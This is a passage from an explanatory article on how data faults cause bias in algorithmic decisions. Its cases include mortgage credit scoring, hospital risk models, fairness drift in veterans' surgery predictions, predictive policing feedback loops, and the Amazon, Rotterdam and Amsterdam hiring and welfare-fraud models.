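w = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

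Here "spread" is how much the group's members differ in creditworthiness, and "noise" is the typical error in their scores. Suppose a bank requires an estimate of at least 70, two groups both average 60, and an applicant from each has a score of 75. If the noise in the first group is half the spread, w is 0.8 and the applicant's estimate is 72, so the bank approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If the noise in the second group is that much larger, w falls to 0.45 and the estimate to 67, so the bank refuses the second applicant.

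In the full model, lenders also use other information, such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the house. They approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. If credit scores had been as informative about minority applicants as about everyone else, the approval rate for minorities would have risen by about 8 percentage points, closing roughly half of the gap. Nearly half of this increase would have come from lenders rejecting fewer people whom it made economic sense to accept.

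For low-income applicants, the approval rate would have risen by only 0.8 points. With better scores, lenders would have identified more good borrowers among them, but also more bad ones they were accepting by mistake. The estimate is less certain for this group because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to them.

The 8 points are probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The calculation assumes equally informative scores without specifying what new data would achieve this. If unstable incomes cause some of the noise, no credit bureau could remove all of it. The model also assumes perfect competition between lenders. The evidence on narrowly accepted borrowers comes from people refinancing mortgages in poorer areas.

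Rejected applicants also lose a chance to build the credit history that would make their next score more reliable. Blattner and Nelson therefore argue that better scoring methods may not be enough, and that people need more opportunities to generate credit data.

### Can these records separate faulty data from real inequality?

The hospital records include patients' active chronic conditions, which provide a second measure of the need the algorithm was supposed to find. Black patients had an average of 1.9 such conditions and White patients 1.2, a real inequality that the algorithm understated. An algorithm that accurately reproduced this inequality would have offered Black patients more help, so equal selection rates would have been the wrong goal.

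The second measure includes a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits. Some of their illnesses may therefore be missing, in which case the true bias was larger than the measured one. Blood test results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who see a doctor.

A more basic objection is that the programme may not help the sickest patients most. Obermeyer and colleagues openly assume that it does, and health systems assume it too. Two equally ill patients may not benefit equally from extra appointments if one lacks transport or trusts the hospital less. The records don't settle which patient should have priority. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the programme could measure the benefit for each group.

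The mortgage records are convincing evidence that the gap comes from the data rather than the scoring model, because Blattner and Nelson changed the model and the gap remained. They are weaker evidence on whether the data are faulty or reflect real inequality. A thin file is a fault in the data, but it may itself result from past discrimination or poverty. People with thin files may also differ from others in ways the records don't show, such as job security, and longer credit histories would then achieve less than the comparison with thicker files suggests.

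The mortgage study also shows why a test for lender prejudice can miss a disadvantage to minority applicants. If banks had held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who narrowly qualified should have defaulted less often than other narrowly qualified borrowers. Instead, 6.9% of these minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others, so the test gave no evidence of a higher standard. Creditworthy minority applicants were still more likely to be turned away because the banks had less reliable information about them.

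For skin images, a laboratory diagnosis provides an independent check on the label, and retraining can test whether missing examples caused a performance gap. Neither method can detect cancers that doctors never examined. Surveys of device reports can't separate label bias from bias caused by missing examples, but they show that the reports rarely give buyers enough information to try.

### Using race in medical prediction

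The care-management algorithm was biased even though it did not use race. Adding race would hardly have helped while the algorithm was still trained to predict cost. Black patients' costs were only 3% to 4% higher than those of White patients with the same score, so including race would have raised Black patients' predicted costs very slightly.

Including race might improve a prediction if the label were better, since the same insurance claims may indicate worse health in a Black patient who has had less care. The objection is that race is a crude stand-in for the actual causes of the difference, such as poor access to doctors, and that a formula may treat the effects of unequal conditions as biological.

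Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For years, the standard US formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, because Black participants in the original research had higher creatinine levels on average for the same kidney function. Critics argued that this could delay treatment for Black patients. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula that leaves out race.

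The same issue complicates the evidence against the care-management algorithm. The measures by which Black patients looked sicker included creatinine and HbA1c, which both differ between ethnic groups, so part of the gap in these two measures may not reflect worse health. The gaps in blood pressure and in the number of chronic conditions don't depend on either test alone, so the main finding holds despite this issue.

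US law forbids the use of race in credit scores, and some researchers have suggested that allowing it might reduce inequality. Blattner and Nelson directly tested whether it would make scores more accurate by building separate models for each group, and found almost no improvement. Knowing that an applicant belongs to a minority doesn't replace missing years of credit history.

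## Studies of how bias changes over time

Most of the tests described so far measure gaps between groups at one moment. After a system's launch, the people who use it, their behaviour and the records about them keep changing, so a gap can widen, close or reverse even if nobody changes the model. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. Many organisations would not notice it because, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), they typically audit a system once, at launch. If a lender's mix of applicants then changes, the gap in selection rates can widen while overall accuracy, which managers are more likely to track, stays the same.

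### New people, new behaviour and new meanings

A model may be used on different people from those in its training data. For example, a bank that used to lend mainly to homeowners may start advertising to students. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged did so within 30 days. In February 2021, the hospital began using the model on a much broader population, and the figure fell to one in 136. Among the kind of patients it had covered before, the figure was still about one in 22, so the reliability of its flags had hardly changed for them.

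The same people can also start to behave differently. In the pandemic, a waiter who had paid every bill on time for ten years might have missed several payments when restaurants closed. His good credit history no longer predicted repayment as well as it had before. If one ethnic group is more likely to work in restaurants, a credit model's errors will grow fastest for that group. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested credit models under simulated recession conditions. The gap in true positive rates by race varied between about 1 and 8 percentage points over the test years, and the gaps between groups shifted most in 2020 and 2021.

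A feature or label can also change its meaning. A popular research dataset from 1994 labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that only about 24% of Americans with an income earned that much at the time. In the 2018 census data they use, about 37% of workers did, so the same label no longer picks out unusually high earners.

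Some measures of fairness are more sensitive to change than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups are sick, and a model flags 80% of the sick people and 20% of the healthy people in both. It flags 32% of each group, and half of those it flags are sick. If the disease rate in one group rises to 40%, the model flags 44% of that group, and 73% of those it flags are sick.

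The true positive rate is still 80% in both groups. An auditor tracking selection rates would find a new 12-point gap, but the gap reflects a real change in who is ill, which the model reproduces correctly. If the symptoms had changed in one group, that group's true positive rate would probably have changed too.

### Ten years of operations on US veterans

Davis, Dorn and colleagues looked for fairness drift in records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used the 172,345 operations from 2013 to build and test three models that predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the predictions every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men.

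Each model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers based the inputs on a risk calculator that American surgeons use, and did not include race. They used past records, so the predictions could not affect patients' treatment or outcomes.

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients affected, 2013 | 1.1% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy, 2013 | 77.6% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
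| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 points | +9.6 points | +9.0 points |
| True positive rate, women minus men | No clear gap | −13.8 points | −17.9 points |
| Accuracy, Black minus White patients | +2.0 points | No clear gap | +1.3 points |
| Updates, 2014 to 2023 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The models were more accurate for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of the women who were readmitted or developed pneumonia. This is possible because the outcomes are rare, so accuracy mostly depends on avoiding false alarms. A model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate at predicting deaths. Women had complications less often than men, and Davis, Dorn and colleagues note that a single threshold will produce some gaps whenever groups have different base rates.

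The researchers left one copy of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its predictions became less well calibrated for patients as a whole. A program called a drift detector compared recent errors with earlier ones, raised an alarm if they had grown and selected a set of recent cases to learn from. A statistical test then chose between keeping the model and making one of three corrections, preferring the smallest change that was good enough. The two simpler corrections use the log-odds of a prediction, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

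new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Intercept correction changes only *a*, which moves everyone's predicted risk up or down. Linear recalibration also changes *b*, which spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Flexible recalibration fits a curve instead of a straight line. All three adjust the output of the existing model without retraining it, and they apply the same correction regardless of sex or race.

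Such a correction can change which cases the model flags. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. An intercept correction that lowers a prediction of 9.3% to 7.3% also lowers one of 10% to about 7.9%, below the study's threshold of 8.8%. The model then raises fewer false alarms but misses more readmissions. The actual updates had this effect, restoring the readmission model's accuracy but pushing its true positive rate below the 2013 level.

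The effects on the gaps between groups varied:

| Gap | Model left unchanged | Model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable difference from the unchanged model |
| Accuracy by race, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Accuracy rose for both groups, but the gap remained |
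| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

The last row is the clearest case in which updating left a wider gap, but whether this was harmful is less clear. In the unchanged pneumonia model, calibration stayed about the same for women and got worse for men, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating improved predictions more for men than for women, which kept the gap from narrowing. A hospital that judged the update only by the gap would reject a model that was better for men and no worse for women.

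Men had ten times as many operations as women, so their data largely determined when the detector raised an alarm and how the correction worked. Separate corrections for each sex might have done better, but the study did not test them or full retraining. It also did not identify why the gaps changed. Davis, Dorn and colleagues call the study exploratory. They used a stricter threshold for significance than usual, but they made many comparisons, so a few of the trends may be due to chance.

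### Stable gaps, and gaps that move by themselves

A model's fairness doesn't always change over time. Ding and colleagues trained a model on US census data from 2014 to predict who earned more than $50,000, and tested it on data from each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates between Black and White people hardly changed. The US had no recession in those years, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would perform after a shock like the pandemic.

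Moving the model to another state had much less predictable effects. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on data from one state and tested it in the other 49, accuracy and the gap could each rise or fall. A correction that equalised selection rates in the first state often failed to do so elsewhere. Correcting the model state by state, instead of once for the whole country, kept the national gap close to zero and raised accuracy from 79.2% to 80.2%. An agency that buys a model from another state therefore needs to test it locally, even if the model is new.

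Some systems calculate a value and use it for years, and the bias can change even while every value stays the same. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor estimates what each home is worth, and owners pay property tax in proportion. The county reassesses a third of its area each year. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) compared the estimates with sale prices and found them too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid more than their share.

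Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000, or 120% of its price, and a $400,000 home at $360,000, or 90% of its price. If the price of the cheaper home then rises 50% and that of the more expensive one rises 25%, the same estimates are 80% and 72% of the new prices. The disadvantage to the owner of the cheaper home is much smaller but hasn't disappeared.

Something similar happened in the county's southern suburbs. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Liu's measure of the imbalance fell by nearly a fifth while the 2017 estimates were still in force. The new machine-learning model that the county introduced there in 2023 had no detectable effect on the imbalance.

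In Chicago, the same model roughly halved the imbalance in 2021. Before the change, if one home sold for twice as much as another, the estimate for the more expensive home was typically about 26% lower as a share of its price. Afterwards, it was about 14% lower. Studies of Chicago alone and of the southern suburbs alone would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the algorithm made taxes fairer.

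The new model was also trained on price rises that didn't always continue. In the southern neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest, they stalled in 2023, so the new estimates were too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the estimates were too low. Recent training data can therefore lead to errors in either direction, depending on how prices change afterwards.

Liu's result for Chicago is less certain than the size of the change suggests. Its statistical significance depends on how it is calculated, and the county had also added better data and a temporary correction meant to stop cheap homes from being overvalued. The study does have an advantage over most research on fairness drift, because the estimates can be checked regularly against sale prices. This can reveal valuation errors, but not societal bias in the prices themselves. If prejudice lowers house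 prices in Black neighbourhoods, accurate estimates will reflect those lower prices.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

A system can also change the data it learns from. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely so that police can patrol there. Police find more crime where they patrol, and the software learns from what they find, which can create a feedback loop.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. Police record 50 offences in the district they patrol and 20 in the other, and each month they patrol the district with more past records.

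| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| True offences per month | 100 | 100 |
| Records at the start | 11 | 10 |
| Records after 1 month | 61 | 30 |
| Records after 6 months | 311 | 130 |
| Records after 12 months | 611 | 250 |

After a year, district A appears to have more than twice as much crime as B. The whole difference comes from one extra record at the start, which may have been due to chance. Retraining the software every month can't correct this, because each month adds another 50 records for A and 20 for B. An analyst could correct it if they knew what share of offences police record in each district. Dividing the year's new records, 600 in A and 240 in B, by those shares, 0.5 and 0.2, gives 1,200 offences in each.

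Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this problem in drug-crime records from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?*. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland and about equally common among all racial groups.

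Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black people at about twice the rate of white people. This disparity arose without a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced the pattern in past arrests. In another simulation, they assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The predicted crime rates in those places then rose further and further above the rates elsewhere.

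The study is good evidence that the records were unrepresentative of drug use, but weaker evidence about policing in practice. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure rather than measuring it. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum states that the estimates assume people commit drug crimes where they live. The news organisation The Markup (2021) notes that the researchers did not have predictions PredPol had actually given to police.

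Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that such loops can occur. Their model represents past records as red and black balls in an urn, one colour for each of two districts. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour, which makes the district more likely to be drawn again.

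If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives settles at a random level that depends on the starting records. If one has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the second eventually receives nearly all patrols, although its fair share, in proportion to crime, would be 52%.

Residents' crime reports reduce the problem because they reach the police regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the second district about 54% of patrols instead of 52%. With estimated drug-use rates for two Oakland districts, it gives the district with more drug use about 66% instead of 61%. Without residents' reports, that district would receive every patrol. These calculations assume that residents report crime equally well in both districts, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is a generous assumption.

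Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the crimes that police discover in the places they visit more often. If officers go to one district on 90% of days and another on 10%, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. If the crime rates are equal, both districts then contribute equally to the data. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this kept the predictions close to the correct proportions. The method requires separate records of discovered and reported crimes, and police have to visit every district at least occasionally.

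### What happened in Los Angeles and Baltimore

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports an experiment with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, and researchers chose at random whether an algorithm or a police analyst produced it. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's maps and the analyst's. Arrests and crime were both about twice as common in the areas the algorithm chose, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

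The algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims usually report, instead of drug arrests. The result is therefore compatible with the Oakland simulation. Brantingham and colleagues are less optimistic about software that uses arrests. The comparison with police analysts can't show that the patrols were fair, since the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps could lead to equally biased arrests.

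The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The same divisions alternated between the two kinds of map, so crimes that police discovered on days with one kind became part of the crime history available for the other. A loop could have affected both kinds of map without creating a difference between them. A better test would assign each district to one method for several years.

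*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older approach that sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. The researchers simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, types of crime and reporting by residents. Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm had the smaller average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight combinations, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

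In some simulations, White neighbourhoods received the extra police, so which neighbourhoods a feedback loop over-polices depends on the city and its records. However, the simulation treats the crimes in Baltimore's police database as the true crimes. If police had already recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods relative to White ones, the study would underestimate the over-policing of Black neighbourhoods.

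### When poorly served users leave

A feedback loop can also make people disappear from the data. If speech recognition software often misunderstands people with a particular accent, some of them will stop using it. The company then has fewer recordings of that accent when it retrains the software, and the remaining speakers may get even worse results.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the number of users in each group like this:

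next month's users = this month's users × share who stay + new users

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups start using a piece of software every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals the software's error rate for that group. If the error rate is 5% for one group and 20% for the other, the groups settle at 20,000 and 5,000 users. The second group ends up as only a fifth of the users supplying data, even though equal numbers keep joining.

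Overall figures can hide this. If the groups started at the same size, the average error rate falls from 12.5% to 8% as the second group shrinks, although the software is no better for anyone. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also warns that overall accuracy can improve as a badly served group leaves.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that a model can become unfair even if it starts out equally accurate for everyone. In one simulation, two groups of equal size began with similar error rates. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger group. After about 300 rounds, accuracy for the smaller group usually fell sharply.

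"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" proposes training the model mainly on the cases it handles worst. The method ignores cases with errors below a cutoff and gives extra weight to the largest errors, without needing to know who belongs to which group. In a test, 1,000 people typed tweets in African American or standard American English using autocomplete software. With the new method, the share of people typing African American English who said they would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. The share for standard English fell slightly.

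Hashimoto and colleagues calculated the long-term effects from participants' answers and did not track whether people left over time. The participants copied assigned tweets, so they may not have spoken the dialect. The researchers advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The method can treat mislabeled data as a badly served minority, because both produce large errors.

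### A monitoring routine

There is little agreed guidance on how to monitor a model after release, according to Davis, Walsh and Matheny. A sensible routine would include these steps:

1. Measure the selection rate, true positive rate, precision and calibration for each group, and report the figures themselves as well as the gaps.
2. Collect fresh outcomes from the people who now use the system. This should include some whom it would normally reject, for example by accepting a small random sample where that is safe and lawful.
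3. Decide in advance what will trigger a review, such as a five-point fall in any group's true positive rate or a large change in who applies. Liu argues that changes in the market, not the calendar, should determine when audits take place.
4. Find out what changed before choosing a remedy. Recalibration may be enough if outcomes have become more or less common, but a changed relationship between features and outcomes usually requires retraining.
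5. Before releasing the new model, test it and the old one on the same fresh cases, which nobody used for training or for deciding when to update.
6. Pause or withdraw the system if no available version is good enough.

Early in the pandemic, hospitals temporarily switched off a model for detecting sepsis after its alerts rose by 43%. Amsterdam abandoned a model for detecting welfare fraud after a pilot. Hospitals that buy software may have no option but to stop using it, because some licences forbid them to recalibrate or retrain it.

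Comparing the old and new models is hard because small samples tend to exaggerate gaps between groups, as Ceross and Zhu (2026) explain in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. Even if two groups have equal true positive rates, one will look better by chance in almost any sample. Since the size of a gap can never be negative, these errors don't cancel out.

In their example, the old model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by five points. If each quarterly check covers 500 suitable people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the measured increase will average only about three points. Averaging ten quarters makes the result look more precise, but it is still about three points.

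An audit's conclusion can also depend on the statistical method. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of updated models and analysed the same data in two ways. One method gave a correct conclusion in 78 audits and a wrong one in 3, with the rest undecided. The other gave a correct conclusion in 376 and a wrong one in 43, including 13 false findings that an update had reduced the gap. An organisation could therefore make its updates look more successful by choosing the method after seeing the results.

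The owner may keep changing the model, which adds to the difficulty for outside auditors. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study how few labelled cases an auditor needs. They assume that updates leave the measure of fairness unchanged, but the veterans' study found that updates sometimes changed the gaps.

### How many people monitoring requires

The main limit on monitoring is the number of people in small groups. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall in a group's true positive rate from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The standard approximation for the number of suitable people needed in each of the two samples is:

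n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

If the group makes up 1% of suitable people, each sample needs about 68,000 suitable people in all. If only a tenth of applicants are suitable, that means around 680,000 applicants before the fall and as many after it. Detecting a fall of 10 points instead of 5 would take far fewer people, but the system would have to become much worse before anyone could be confident of the change.

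Even the veterans' study was too small for some purposes. It included about 3,700 operations on women per quarter from 2014 onwards, and fewer than 1% of the women died within 30 days. At that rate, recording 680 deaths would take more than four and a half years. A hospital could oversample women when checking predictions, but this wouldn't increase the number of outcomes. Hospitals could combine their results, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest for small organisations, but a combined figure might hide a problem at one hospital.

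### When retraining helps

Retraining is most useful when the old data no longer matches current conditions and the new labels are accurate, as in the simulated electricity company with outdated records of women. A real organisation has to check that the relevant conditions have changed. It also needs enough recent records of each group, since discarding old data can leave a small group with hardly any.

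A newer dataset will reproduce an inequality that still exists. Ding and colleagues compared models trained to predict incomes above $50,000 on data from 1994 and on a dataset about 32 times as large from 2018. The true positive rate rose from 58.0% to 66.5% for White people and from 46.5% to 51.7% for Black people, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. They attribute the lasting gap to social inequality, combined with the fact that census answers can't predict income perfectly. The comparison isn't exact, because the data came from different surveys and $50,000 was worth less in 2018, but it's a good reason not to expect time and more data to close such a gap.

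Retraining a model can add a new bias if the model influenced the outcomes in its new training data. This can happen in policing, and also when medical treatment succeeds. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients whom a model flags would return to hospital without extra help. Nurses visit all the flagged patients, which prevents 10 readmissions per 100 English speakers but only 2 per 100 patients who speak little English. The readmission rates in the new records are therefore 10% and 18%. A model retrained on these records will give English speakers lower risk scores, and some of them may lose the visits that were keeping them out of hospital.

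The hospital's records in this example are accurate, and more of them would only strengthen the false pattern. To avoid that pattern, the hospital needs to record who received visits and estimate what would have happened to those patients without the visits. It can estimate this roughly by comparing similar patients who did and did not receive visits. If there aren't enough nurses to visit everyone, it could get a better estimate by choosing at random among equally eligible patients.

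## Investigations, court cases and legal duties

Journalists and litigants sometimes obtain training data, code and internal evaluations that outside testers can't. With these, they can trace how a fault in the data led to a particular decision and who was harmed. They can't tell how common such faults are, because the cases that become public are not a random sample. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model is one of the best documented in the world largely because Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities contacted by journalists to hand its model over. The other cities' models may be better or worse.

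Legal cases also need careful reading. A complaint contains allegations, which the other side usually disputes. A settlement ends the dispute, normally without a decision on who was right. A court or regulator makes a finding only when it rules after weighing the evidence.

### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to pick out the best job applicants. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) cited five people who knew the project and reported for Reuters that the software gave each applicant between one and five stars. It learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015, Amazon had noticed that the scores for applicants to software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

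Goodman explains in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made the tool treat some of these terms neutrally but could not be sure that it wouldn't find other signs of an applicant's sex, and the company eventually closed the project. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Nobody has identified an applicant who lost a job because of it.

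The high share of CVs from men is not enough to explain the case, though it is often given as the reason. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. Penalising the word "women's" would not help a model predict who gets hired, because applicants with that word on their CVs do as well as anyone else. The word becomes a disadvantage if the company hired a smaller share of the women, in which case the fault may lie in the label. It also becomes a disadvantage if the software has a design fault and favours CVs that resemble those of existing staff, who in this example are 80% men.

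Goodman describes the tool as searching for résumés like those in its training data, which fits the design explanation better. Amazon has never published the label or the method, so the question remains open. The answer affects the remedy, because adding women's résumés could help a tool that measures resemblance but would not correct a record of prejudiced hiring.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

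About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them with a machine-learning model built with the consultancy Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly 1,000 of those with the highest scores. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they analysed the model for Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. Rotterdam gave them the model and its code after nearly two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed part of it in a file of charts.

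In some investigations, officials only checked documents. In others, they visited people at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. The city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. It is unknown how many of those decisions were mistaken.

The model learned from the city's past investigations, using the investigators' conclusions as labels. The city had picked some people at random and others because of anonymous tips or because it was looking into a theme, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks.

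Braun and colleagues outline how a sample like this can mislead even if every label is correct. To illustrate with numbers invented here, suppose that 20% of women and 20% of men on welfare have broken a rule, but that tips lead to a rule-breaker half the time. If 80% of the women's records come from tips and the rest from random checks, 44% of the women in the data are rule-breakers. If the proportions are reversed for men, the figure is 26%. A model trained on this data will treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. Collecting more records in the same way would repeat the error, but using only random checks would avoid it.

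The training data included only 52 people under 27. About 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients were that young, so a representative dataset would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important feature in the model, and younger people received higher scores. Two problems may have contributed to this. Fifty-two people are too few to learn from, and if most of them came from targeted investigations, they were also more likely than other young people to have broken a rule.

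Braun and colleagues tested what raised a score by running two copies of the training data through the model, identical except for one characteristic, much as in a paired résumé test. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to receive a high-risk score, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the researchers changed several characteristics together, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men to be flagged, although some of the resulting profiles would be unusual in real life.

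The language result comes from the design choice to include about 20 features, out of the model's 315, that recorded something about language. In Rotterdam, language is a proxy for ethnic origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, has concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination. Other features recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance.

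Braun and colleagues could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. An accurate model would also flag more young people if they broke the rules more often, but this model was not very accurate. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If that means 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample, about two in three of the people it sent to investigators had done nothing wrong.

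Rotterdam could have found out more than the journalists did, because its random checks gave it outcomes for an unbiased sample of recipients. It could have used these to measure the model's errors for each group. The city had also written code to test whether some groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but it confirmed that nobody had used the code. It paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data risked producing biased results, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and that it now considers the language features an unacceptable proxy.

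Data played a smaller part in the better-known Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A machine-learning model selected some of the parents for checks, and the Dutch data protection authority criticised the use of Dutch nationality as a factor in the model. Braun and colleagues write that it is still unclear how large a role the model played. Much of the damage came from repayment rules under which a family could lose its whole allowance over a small mistake, and better data would not have changed those rules.

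### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to build an unbiased model to screen new welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to an investigator. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The model used 15 features, none of which recorded sex, ethnic background or nationality. When journalists asked for the documents in 2023, the city complied immediately, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what they found.

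The training data again came from past investigations. More than half the people in it were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of actual recipients. The label was a caseworker's judgement, and the city acknowledged that it was open to interpretation.

The table gives the results of the original model for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. The first row is calculated from the others.

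| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as worth investigating | 47% | 60% |
| Flagged by the model | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on most of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The COMPAS dispute had the same pattern and the same cause, unequal base rates. Here the base rates are caseworkers' opinions. The 13-point gap in the first row could be partly label bias, if caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreigners, and partly real, if people new to the country make more mistakes on Dutch forms. Amsterdam had no independent measure to separate the two.

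The city decided to equalise the third row, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It saw needless investigations as the harm and wanted each group to face the same risk of them. When the city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The model was supposed to improve on the caseworkers, who were also biased. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

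Amsterdam responded by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less weight to everybody else. A standard formula that produces this pattern is:

weight = share of records expected if nationality and label were unrelated / actual share of records

Suppose half the applicants are Western, and 40% of Western and 60% of non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating. Western applicants with that label make up 20% of the records. They would make up 25% if nationality and label were unrelated, so the method gives each a weight of 1.25. Non-Western applicants with the label make up 30% instead of 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.83. In the weighted data, the label is equally common in both groups, so features correlated with nationality are much less useful to the model. The method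 removes the original gap whether it was real or false.

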